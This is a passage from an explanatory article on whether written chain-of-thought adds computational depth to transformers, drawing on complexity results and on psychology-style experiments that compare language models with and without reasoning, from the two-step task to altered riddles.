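Reasoning text is wasted when a single forward pass would have given the same answer. But according to computational theory, some problems can't be solved in a single pass, however well the model was trained, though for the most natural examples this depends on an unproved conjecture.

### Layers, tokens and depth

During a forward pass, the network holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token of the text. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. A layer can compute all its new vectors in parallel because none of them depends on another. A longer text therefore adds more parallel work, but it doesn't lengthen the longest series of calculations in which each depends on the result of the one before. In a network of 60 layers, that series is about 60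 layers long whether the prompt is a line or a book.

Each written token lengthens the series of layers a calculation can pass through. The top layer's result determines the token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and all 60 layers can then work on it. After 100 written tokens, a calculation may have gone through as many as 6,000 layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that runs a fixed number of times as a "shallow circuit". The depth of a transformer's computation can grow with the size of the problem only if the number of written tokens grows too.

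### Following a ball under five cups

In a shell game with five cups, a ball starts under cup 2 and a player makes eight swaps: 1 with 2, 2 with 5, 1 with 4, 3 with 4, 4 with 5, 1 with 3, 2 with 3, and 1 with 5. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time and find it under cups 1, 1, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 5. A network can't do this for a long list of swaps in a single pass, because each position depends on the previous one and the network has a fixed number of layers.

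It could combine neighbouring swaps instead. Together, the first two swaps move a ball in cup 1 to cup 5, one in cup 2 to cup 1, and one in cup 5 to cup 2, and leave cups 3 and 4 unchanged. One round of calculation could work out the combined effect of all four pairs at once, a second could merge the four results into two, and a third could merge those into one. A thousand swaps would need ten rounds and a million would need twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence of swaps would still need more rounds than any fixed number of layers could perform.

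With two cups, the ball changes sides at every swap, so the network can take a shortcut and compute only whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Three and four cups have similar but more complicated shortcuts. The rearrangements of up to four objects form what algebraists call a "soluble" group, which breaks down into simple counting problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a common idealised transformer can solve every soluble tracking problem in one pass. The rearrangements of five objects do not form a soluble group, and five is the smallest number of cups for which nobody knows a shortcut.

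Written steps make the task easy for any number of swaps. After each swap, the model writes the number of the cup that holds the ball. To produce the next number, it counts the numbers it has already written to find the next swap in the list, then applies that swap to the ball's last position. This takes the same few layers for the ten-thousandth swap as for the tenth.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this problem using the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote the running result after each move were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased those results before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Models trained to answer directly could manage only short lists, though those with more layers could handle longer ones before failing.

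### The main theorems

The general results describe how a transformer's abilities change as the number of written steps grows with n, the number of tokens in the problem. They use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them.

Earlier work had shown that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC0, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits may use majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on, so the circuits can count. The five-cup problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, like the number of rounds in the pairing method. It is one of the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that if TC0 circuits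 could solve it, they could solve every other problem in the class.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written steps add.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | The ball under two cups |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need memory that grows with log n | None known where these steps help |
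| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, and some others | The ball under five cups |
| Some power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of n | Systems of linear equations |

With about n² steps, a transformer can also determine whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. Researchers think this is impossible in a single pass.

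The proof uses the written tokens as a computer's memory. Each token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The token gives the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network adds up the moves so far and looks for the last token that records a write there. Merrill and Sabharwal built this lookup from a "layer-norm hash", which turns each position into a vector so that two vectors match perfectly only when the positions are equal. A transformer can therefore reproduce t steps of the machine by writing t tokens.

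The limits come from the reverse simulation, in which an ordinary computer imitates the transformer. For an input of length n, the computer needs at most roughly t² + n² steps to imitate a transformer that writes t steps, ignoring smaller factors, because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones. If t grows polynomially with n, so does that total, so the transformer can't solve any problem outside P.

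The constructions assume an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects and gives the rest none. They also assume slightly more flexible normalisation than the standard design has. The limits hold without either assumption, but both the constructions and the limits assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, just enough to represent positions and counts.

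According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues had earlier shown that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock face) that they probably can't solve without one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with T written steps can do the work of a circuit with about T gates, in effect by writing down one gate's output at a time. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can therefore solve the problems in P/poly, a class larger than P because it allows a different circuit for each length of input.

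### What rests on conjecture

Nobody has proved that a log-precision transformer cannot solve the five-cup problem in a single pass. The pairing method needs more rounds as the problem grows, but a cleverer method might not, and in that case TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Researchers widely believe they differ, but a proof seems distant. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) list as a big open problem whether TC0 circuits could solve everything in NEXP, a much larger class in which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

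Wide belief in a hardness assumption is weaker evidence for it than it used to be, because several such assumptions were refuted in the autumn of 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it and treats P versus NP as still open. The theorems about written steps don't depend on either question.

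The cup example does depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, which is also still unproven. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, listed the question as unsolved in August 2026. Judging by the theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI's large October release of mathematical results did not settle it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a major separation for circuits that add and multiply. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result provides no technique for separating traditional classes, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, also from November, still treats TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption.

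Some separations between models with and without written steps have been proved. If a transformer's numerical precision stays fixed as the text grows, a single pass falls within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. AC0 circuits can't determine whether a count is odd or even, so such a model would need written steps to follow a ball under just two cups through a long enough list of swaps. This result applies to a much weaker model, though, since it can't count.

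Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved a more general separation for log-precision transformers without relying on a conjecture. Let CoT(r) be the set of problems that these transformers can solve with a number of written steps proportional to r. For any reasonable r that is at least n, and any ε above zero, CoT(r) is strictly smaller than CoT(r^(1+ε)). For example, transformers can solve more problems with n^1.01 steps than with n.

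A rough version of the proof starts from the fact that an ordinary computer can imitate r written steps in at most about r³ steps. By a classical theorem from the 1960s, some problems take a computer more than r³ steps but no more than r⁹, and a transformer can solve those by writing r⁹ tokens. So r⁹ written steps can solve problems that r steps cannot. To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues padded the input with blank symbols, which makes a given number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If a slight increase in steps never made more problems solvable, padding would extend that result to one increase after another, until r⁹ steps solved no more than r, which contradicts the rough version.

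Their theorem does not compare different numbers of steps below n, where the padding argument fails. But models that write nothing can't solve more problems than models that write n steps, so the theorem still implies that some problems in P require written steps, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. The proof doesn't give an everyday example of such a problem, and showing that the cups problem requires written steps still depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

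### Dots in place of reasoning

Writing tokens also gives the network more room to calculate, even if the tokens mean nothing. Wei and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots in 2022, but in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to use such "filler tokens" to work out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. This problem suits filler tokens because there are many triples to check and no check needs the result of another, so the network can do some of the checking at each dot.

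The models could learn to use the dots, but only from the right training examples. In one test, researchers trained them on a mix of dot sequences and written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results. The models then stayed at baseline when they used dots on problems of length 12 and 14. One model got over 95% right at length 10, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

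Large general-purpose models now benefit somewhat from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%. A counting sequence ("1 2 3" and so on) raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because each token can draw only on the text before it. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also gained from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning.

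These gains need not come from extra reasoning steps, since two steps already fit within the layers of a large network. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no result from the top layer back to the bottom. The network could process all 50 at once, along with the question, so they make the calculation wider without making it deeper, even if the model writes them itself. In the cup problem, a written "4" lets the next pass start from the ball's current position, whereas after a dot the next pass has to work out that position again from the original list.

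He and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling. This holds for every transformer, regardless of its training.

### Depth without text

A model can also add depth without writing tokens. In latent reasoning, it feeds an internal vector back to its first layer without first turning it into a token. Coconut, for example, uses the final vector from one pass as part of the input to the next. This lengthens the series of dependent calculations just as a written token does, but the vector can carry much more information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector contains thousands of numbers.

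A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing an answer. Each loop updates the vectors for all the tokens, so the pairing method works for a list of any length as long as the number of loops can grow. A thousand swaps would take about ten loops, compared with a thousand written positions. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of rounds. It also cites a result that looping can solve problems that written steps can't when the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

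Another approach is to change the layer itself, as in Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent alternative to attention. It keeps a table of numbers that it updates at each token and passes on to the next within the same layer, so the depth of the calculation grows with the length of the input, even in one pass. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, one version can solve every tracking problem with finitely many states, including the five cups. The limits on single-pass answers are therefore limits of the ordinary transformer, and a model with recurrent layers may need written steps for fewer problems.

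### Possible computation and actual deliberation

Most of these theorems show that suitable network parameters exist, but training may fail to find them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports on transformers trained directly on tracking problems. In the easiest problems, each variable receives a value once and keeps it. Transformers can in theory solve these at any length, but the trained ones failed on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Transformers can also fail in practice long before they reach the theoretical limit, which can be very high. If each round of the pairing method took one layer, 60 layers would be enough for more swaps than any prompt could hold.

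The ceiling theorem is more informative about trained models, because it applies to all of them. If a model scores above a task's ceiling, its success must depend on what it wrote. The text may still be unfaithful or even unreadable, since a private code for the cups would work as well as their numbers. For most ordinary tasks, including competition mathematics, the ceiling is unknown. A task whose worst cases are too hard for one pass may be easy in nearly all the cases people ask about. If the ball in a puzzle book's problems always ended up under the middle cup, a model could learn to answer "3" without following any swaps. For such tasks, researchers have to test by experiment whether a model depends on its steps.

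A task can also require written steps without requiring deliberation. Following the ball takes many calculations that build on earlier ones, but it involves no goal and no choice between options. A model could write down the positions just because training had made that its usual response to a list of swaps. Goal-directed control, in turn, may require very little depth. The rat that stops pressing for a spoiled pellet combines only two facts, which a network could do in one pass.

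Depth matters to deliberation when the results of the options lie many steps ahead. Suppose a model has to choose between two long lists of cup swaps and wins if the ball ends under cup 3. To choose well, it has to work out where the ball ends up under each list. If the usual conjecture is true, an ordinary transformer can't do that in one pass once the lists are long enough. Written steps would let it track the ball through each list. It might still not choose according to the goal, which an experimenter could test by making cup 4 the winning cup and leaving the lists unchanged.

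## Psychological experiments run with and without reasoning

Choosing well between two lists of cup swaps requires working out where each list leads. Psychologists use a shorter game of this kind to measure how much people plan and how much they repeat choices that were rewarded. Language models can play the game in text, so researchers can compare the models' choices with and without written reasoning.

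### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the two-step task in 2011. In the version that researchers give to language models, the player looks for treasure in space. Each round, the player first chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship has a fixed 70% chance of reaching the chosen planet and a 30% chance of reaching the other. Each planet has two aliens, and the player picks one to trade with and receives either treasure or junk. An alien's chance of giving treasure starts somewhere between 25% and 75% and drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

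Suppose the player boards the ship to X, lands on Y by chance, and gets treasure there. A model-free chooser boards the ship to X again because doing so has just led to a reward. A model-based chooser has learned that Y is a good place to trade, so it switches to the ship to Y, which gets there more reliably. The two choosers react differently only after rare landings like this one.

| Last round | Model-free chooser | Model-based chooser |
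|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Tends to repeat the ship | Tends to repeat the ship |
| Usual planet, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Other planet, treasure | Tends to repeat the ship | Tends to switch |
| Other planet, junk | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat the ship |

The usual score measures how much treasure's effect on repeating a choice depends on whether the ship landed on its usual planet. Suppose a player chooses the same ship again 80% of the time after treasure on the usual planet and 40% of the time after junk there, but 40% of the time after treasure on the other planet and 80% of the time after junk there. Treasure raises repetition by 40 percentage points after a usual landing and lowers it by 40 after a rare one, so the score is 80 points. A purely model-free player would score zero.

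Researchers can also fit a mixing weight, w, which runs from 0 for purely model-free control to 1 for purely model-based control. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this model, in which each ship's value is

w × (value from looking ahead) + (1 − w) × (value stored from past reward)

Suppose the better alien on Y gives treasure 70% of the time and the better alien on X 40%. Looking ahead gives the ship to Y a value of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 and the ship to X a value of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the lucky trip has raised the stored value of the ship to X to 0.65, and the stored value of the ship to Y is 0.50, a player with w = 0.5 values the ship to X at 0.57 and the ship to Y at 0.555, and so narrowly favours the ship to X. If w is above about 0.56, the player favours the ship to Y.

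People typically show a mixture of the two patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment in which overloading people's working memory made them less model-based, so in people the score does seem to track something close to Type 2 thinking. A high score is evidence against mere repetition of rewarded choices, but it does not establish planning, because a player can get one without simulating anything at the moment of choice. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), animals could have passed the older tests of changed reward by storing a prediction of which situations usually follow an action and combining it with their current value. The same method works with the spaceships because their odds stay fixed.

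### GPT-3 without written reasoning

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran 200 games of 20 rounds each with the largest GPT-3 model. A program described the earlier rounds in plain sentences and asked which planet to fly to, and GPT-3 answered without writing any reasoning. After a rare landing, it became less likely to choose the same ship again if it had found treasure and more likely if it had found junk, though the effect of junk was weaker. A model-based chooser would change its choices in the same directions.

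Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach to the task. If so, a language model can choose in a goal-directed way without producing a train of thought, as a rat can. They also noted that this seemed at odds with another of their results, in which GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three problems of a well-known reasoning test.

A much simpler rule would have produced the same choices. In this version of the game, the ships and planets share names. A line of the history might record that the player boarded the ship to Y, arrived at X and received treasure. A model that names whichever planet last appeared next to "treasure", and avoids one that appeared next to "junk", will switch ships after a rare landing that yields treasure and stay after one that yields junk. Its choices would look model-based even if it had learned nothing about where the ships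 go. In a different game, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 tended to repeat options it had seen more often. They attributed this partly to its training, since a phrase that has just occurred in a text is likely to occur again, so a rule based on copying names is plausible.

Changing the labels would test this explanation. *Centaur* (2024), which presents human experiments as text, has a version in which the player presses O or N and ends up in state C or S, so copying the name of the rewarded state would not give a valid answer. However, the player can also read in the instructions which key usually leads to which state, so a model does not have to learn the connection from experience.

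### Asking models to reason first

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 language models seven psychological experiments, including the two-step task. Larger models tended to be more model-based. The researchers then added one of two instructions to the question for five models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1, Claude 2 and LLaMA 2). Chain-of-thought prompting told the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each. "Take a step back" prompting told it to first state the key concepts and principles, then reason from them.

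Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average model-based score by 64.59%, and the step-back prompt raised it by 118.59%. In a separate task about estimating probabilities, chain-of-thought prompting produced a larger gain than the step-back prompt, 9.01% against 3.10%. Reasoning text can therefore shift how a model chooses, and the effect may depend on the kind of reasoning.

The percentages are relative to each model's score without the prompts, and some of those scores were already high. The proprietary models that could handle the task were at least as model-based as people when they answered directly, and GPT-4 was well above the human level. Such a model becomes less like a person if the prompts make it more model-based, since people mix the two strategies. A small change can also be a large percentage when the starting score is low. Five models are too few to show how widely the effect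 holds, and Coda-Forno and colleagues call the analysis an initial observation.

Model-free and model-based players earn the same amount of treasure on average in this game, so a model gains nothing from the extra planning. The rise in the score therefore reflects a change of strategy, not better play. If a player should reason only when the benefit justifies the extra computation, one that knew the payoffs would not do the extra planning. *CogBench* also kept the shared names for ships and planets. A chain of thought containing only "planet X had treasure yesterday" would make the copying rule easier to apply, which could raise the score on its own.

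The models may also have been trained on articles that explain the two-step task and describe what a planner does after a rare landing. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) raise this problem in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* for studies that describe models as anxious, addicted or helpless. A model trained on accounts of how people behave can produce the expected behaviour by extrapolating from those accounts, without any process like the human one. None of the 43 studies they audited had ruled this out. Generating a new game each time, as *CogBench* did, prevents a model from reciting a stored game but not from recognising the type of game. The risk is greater for newer models, because plain-text records of people playing the two-step task have been public since 2024.

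To check whether a model that switches after a rare landing is planning or continuing a familiar story, researchers can ask separate models to predict what a person given the same text would do, a method Schulz and Scheuber propose for psychiatric experiments. If those models also predict the switch, the switch alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Tests with reasoning models have added little so far. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov et al., 2026) reran the *CogBench* tasks on three sizes of Qwen3, a model whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. Switching the mode is a better design than comparing prompts, but the two-step task was run for only one session of about 25 rounds. A session of that length contains seven or eight rare landings, perhaps four of which end in treasure, so one or two chance choices could reverse the result.

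*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a different game, in which players discover new elements by combining old ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance and repeated combinations it had already tried less often than ordinary models did, though o1 did better than DeepSeek-R1. The models also differed in their training, so written reasoning may not explain the gap.

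*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) provides some evidence about what reasoning training adds to the text itself. It compared thinking models with ordinary ones from seven model families and found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of the thinking models' responses and 3% to 15% of the ordinary models'. On two of the test sets, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, planning and keeping track of the goal were almost equally common in both kinds of model, so more visible self-correction is not a sign of more planning.

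### Cognitive reflection problems

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people override a tempting first answer. One of its problems asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. GPT-3 got this problem and two others wrong when Binz and Schulz tested it.

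The original problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test are so famous that their solutions may be in a model's training data. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) therefore used 150 new problems, 50 for each of the test's three patterns. In an example of the first pattern, a camera and a potato cost $1.40 together, the camera costs $1 less than the potato, and the solver has to find the camera's price. In an example of the second, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, and the solver has to find how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets. In the third pattern, something doubles in size every day, and the solver has to find when it reached half its final size. About 450 people answered a sample of the new problems and got 38% right.

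A late version of GPT-3 got 5% right and gave the tempting answer 80% of the time. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it wrote out its reasoning every time. Correct answers rose to 28% and tempting ones fell to 29%, while other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. More than half of the tempting answers that disappeared were therefore replaced by other mistakes. The prompt also named a suitable method, so some of the gain may have come from that hint.

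ChatGPT models usually wrote out steps without being asked. When the researchers told them to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, accuracy fell only from 95% to 88% for the GPT-4 version and did not change significantly for the GPT-3.5 version, which had solved 59%. The models evidently didn't need the written steps for most of the problems they solved. Hagendorff and colleagues describe this as a well-developed intuition, like that of a person who has seen many such problems.

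They showed how a model could acquire one. They gave the older GPT-3 model some solved problems of the same pattern before each new question and still let it answer directly. On the jacket problems its accuracy went from 2% to 92% after two examples. The doubling problems needed seven examples to go from 12% to 92%, and the price problems about 30 to go from zero to 78%. Each pattern has a short recipe:

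- **Jackets:** repeat the stated time.
- **Doubling:** subtract one day from the total.
- **Prices:** subtract the stated difference from the total and halve the result.

A model can follow these recipes without detecting the trap. Some smaller GPT-3 models got a few jacket problems right by repeating the most frequent number in the question.

Fewer errors therefore don't necessarily show goal-directed control. A model may solve the jacket problem because it understands that the tailors work in parallel, or because it has been drilled on sentences of that shape. The steps of a written solution can be drilled too. The tempting answer also need not come from a fixed "fast" mode. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on 200 variants of each problem at successive points in their initial training, before any training in reasoning. As training continued, a 32-billion-parameter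 model switched back and forth between favouring the tempting answer and the correct one, as if the two were competing learned responses.

Accuracy also depends on skill. A model may pursue the goal of solving a problem but fail because it is bad at algebra, as GPT-3 often was. Everitt and colleagues try to separate a model's use of its abilities from the abilities themselves. They cite a 2024 finding that chain of thought can increase or reduce goal-directedness, depending on the case.

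### Thinking mode and moral judgments

Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison because the same network can answer with its thinking mode on or off. If the answers reliably differ, the setting caused the difference, but it may have done so through the content of the reasoning, through the extra computation that any tokens allow, or because the developer trained the model to respond differently in the two modes. If the answers are the same, the reasoning may not have affected the answer, or it may have produced the same answer the model would have given without it.

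In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B 100 moral dilemmas, ranging from runaway trolleys to pandemic triage. Each model answered each dilemma three times with reasoning and three times without, giving a verdict and naming the ethical theory behind it. Madur then compared the majority answers from the two modes.

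The verdict differed with and without thinking on 1% of dilemmas for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The theory the models named to justify their verdict differed more often, on 9% to 19% of dilemmas. Chance could account for a good part of both differences, because answers also varied across three identical requests in the same mode. The verdict varied on up to 7% of dilemmas and the theory on 4% to 22%. These results are therefore only weak evidence that reasoning mainly changes the justification.

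The average also obscures a difference between easy and hard cases. All five models agreed without thinking on 79 dilemmas, many of them textbook examples whose usual answers were probably in the training data. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed without thinking, and 6.7 agreed with thinking. This increase is suggestive, but Madur notes that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

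Thirty of the 100 dilemmas were ten cases written in three versions each, differing only in details such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek's verdict changed with the version in three of the ten cases without thinking, and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two cases to one, and no model got worse. A verdict that ignores an irrelevant detail looks more like applying a principle and less like reacting to a cue, but these improvements amount to only one or two cases per model.

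The amount of "thinking" also varied widely between models. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, about two sentences, while Qwen used 2,639. Claude's stability is therefore very weak evidence of what long reasoning would do to its verdicts. Gemini's lowest setting still allowed a little reasoning, so for that model Madur compared a minimal amount with a low one.

### Theory of mind

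Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. HiToM has stories in which people move objects and sometimes deceive each other, with questions about beliefs up to four levels deep (what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on). ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. Only two of the models, both from the Qwen3 family, used the same weights with and without reasoning.

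| Questions | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Thinking raised both models' scores on ToMBench and lowered them on ToMATO. On HiToM, it lowered the smaller model's score and raised the larger one's. Even when a model solved a similar number of questions with and without thinking, it could solve quite different ones. On HiToM's deepest questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 in both modes, another 49 only with thinking and 39 only without.

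More reasoning effort could lower scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, well above its result in either mode. They conclude that prolonged deliberation harms this kind of social reasoning.

A limit on response length could also make stopping early look helpful, even if longer reasoning did no harm. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and responses cut off before an answer were presumably counted as wrong. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at roughly four characters per token, which is around the limit.

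Removing the multiple-choice options from HiToM gave more insight into how the models chose their answers. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's with thinking rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B's without thinking fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the published example, the model with options searched for reasons to accept one of them, while the model without options followed the story step by step. A person deliberating about where Emma will look for a pumpkin works out what Emma has seen. A model that looks for support for each listed container may never do this, even though its written reasoning resembles deliberation.

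### Nudges in an online shop

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without restricting them. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested two nudges on 3,600 simulated shoppers. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used a web browser to buy groceries for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. Half of the shoppers ran with reasoning off and half with reasoning set to high. One version of the shop had a product already selected, another had a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction, and a third had no nudge.

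The researchers regarded the preselected product as a nudge that acts on automatic thinking and the satisfaction label as one that acts on reflective thinking. They nudged half of the shoppers towards each product, so if the nudges had no effect, the target product should have been chosen 50% of the time, as it was in the shop without nudges. Reasoning slightly weakened the effect of preselection: shoppers chose the target about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with it. It slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label, from 96% to 98%.

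Again, the average hides large differences between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is about chance, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's compliance with the satisfaction label from 91% to 99%. Some of the Claude models' scores were already 100% and could not rise.

Halimeh and colleagues first checked that their reasoning setting resembled System 2 by having the models count letters in words. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%, and most of the gain came on invented words that the models could not have memorised. This confirms that the setting allows useful step-by-step work, but not that the shoppers used that work to weigh their purchases.

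It is also unclear which choices in the shop were mistakes. The user had asked only for the agent's preferred product, so the agent had no stated reason to reject a preselected loaf of bread. The satisfaction label gave some reason to expect a better product, so following it could be a sensible way to please the guests. It could equally be a learned response to words like "highest satisfaction". To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the agent a purpose that the labelled product doesn't serve, for instance by mentioning that one of the guests cannot eat it.

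## Familiar problems with a changed goal or condition

Researchers change a detail in a famous puzzle so that the well-known answer becomes wrong, then test whether a model still gives it. Training has made that answer a strong response, much as practice strengthens a rat's lever pressing, but the changed detail removes the reason for giving it. If written reasoning works like deliberation, it should override the familiar answer.

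Altering a familiar puzzle is the nearest common counterpart to outcome devaluation, though an imperfect one. Devaluation changes what the rat wants without changing what the lever does. In an altered puzzle, the goal is still to answer correctly, but the change affects which answer is correct. Experimenters also know how often a rat has earned its pellet, while nobody outside the developer can say how often a puzzle appeared in a model's training.

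### Riddles without the trick

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. Someone who still says that the horse is named Friday is answering the original riddle.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and an altered version of each that had no trick. Each model answered every item ten times. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 adults who took the same test got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten of the models' mistakes on altered riddles, the model had looked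 for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that there was none, but every other model looked for one more than a third of the time.

The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it, and the less often they solved its altered version. This resembles Adams's finding that heavily trained rats kept pressing after devaluation. The riddle result is only a correlation, and the best-known riddles may differ from the others in ways that make their altered versions harder.

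Some of the altered items are also odd questions. One describes a boat full of people with more than one person on board and asks how that is possible. A reader could reasonably suspect a trick, since people don't usually ask for an explanation of the obvious. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense, which deals with part of this problem, and the human participants coped with the same questions.

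All nine models answered with thinking mode off and gave only a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore shows that models from early 2026 still had the habit, but it did not test whether longer reasoning would have overridden it.

### ReasoningTrap

The most direct evidence on that question is older and counts against reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems. Eighty are puzzles based on ten classics. In one, an attendant has to find room for a new car in a garage with infinitely many spaces. In the classic version every space is taken and all the cars have to move along, but here the garage is only partly full, so the new car can go in any empty space. In another, the task is to measure exactly three gallons of water using a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon jug. The other 84 are competition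 mathematics problems with an added condition. A language model proposed five changes to each original problem, a second model filtered them, and a person checked the ones that remained.

Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which the reasoning went wrong:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model considers several readings of the problem, drifts between them and never settles on the plain one.
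- **Input distrust:** the model decides that the unusual condition must be a typing or translation error.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows some of the instructions, often the last or most prominent, and ignores the rest.

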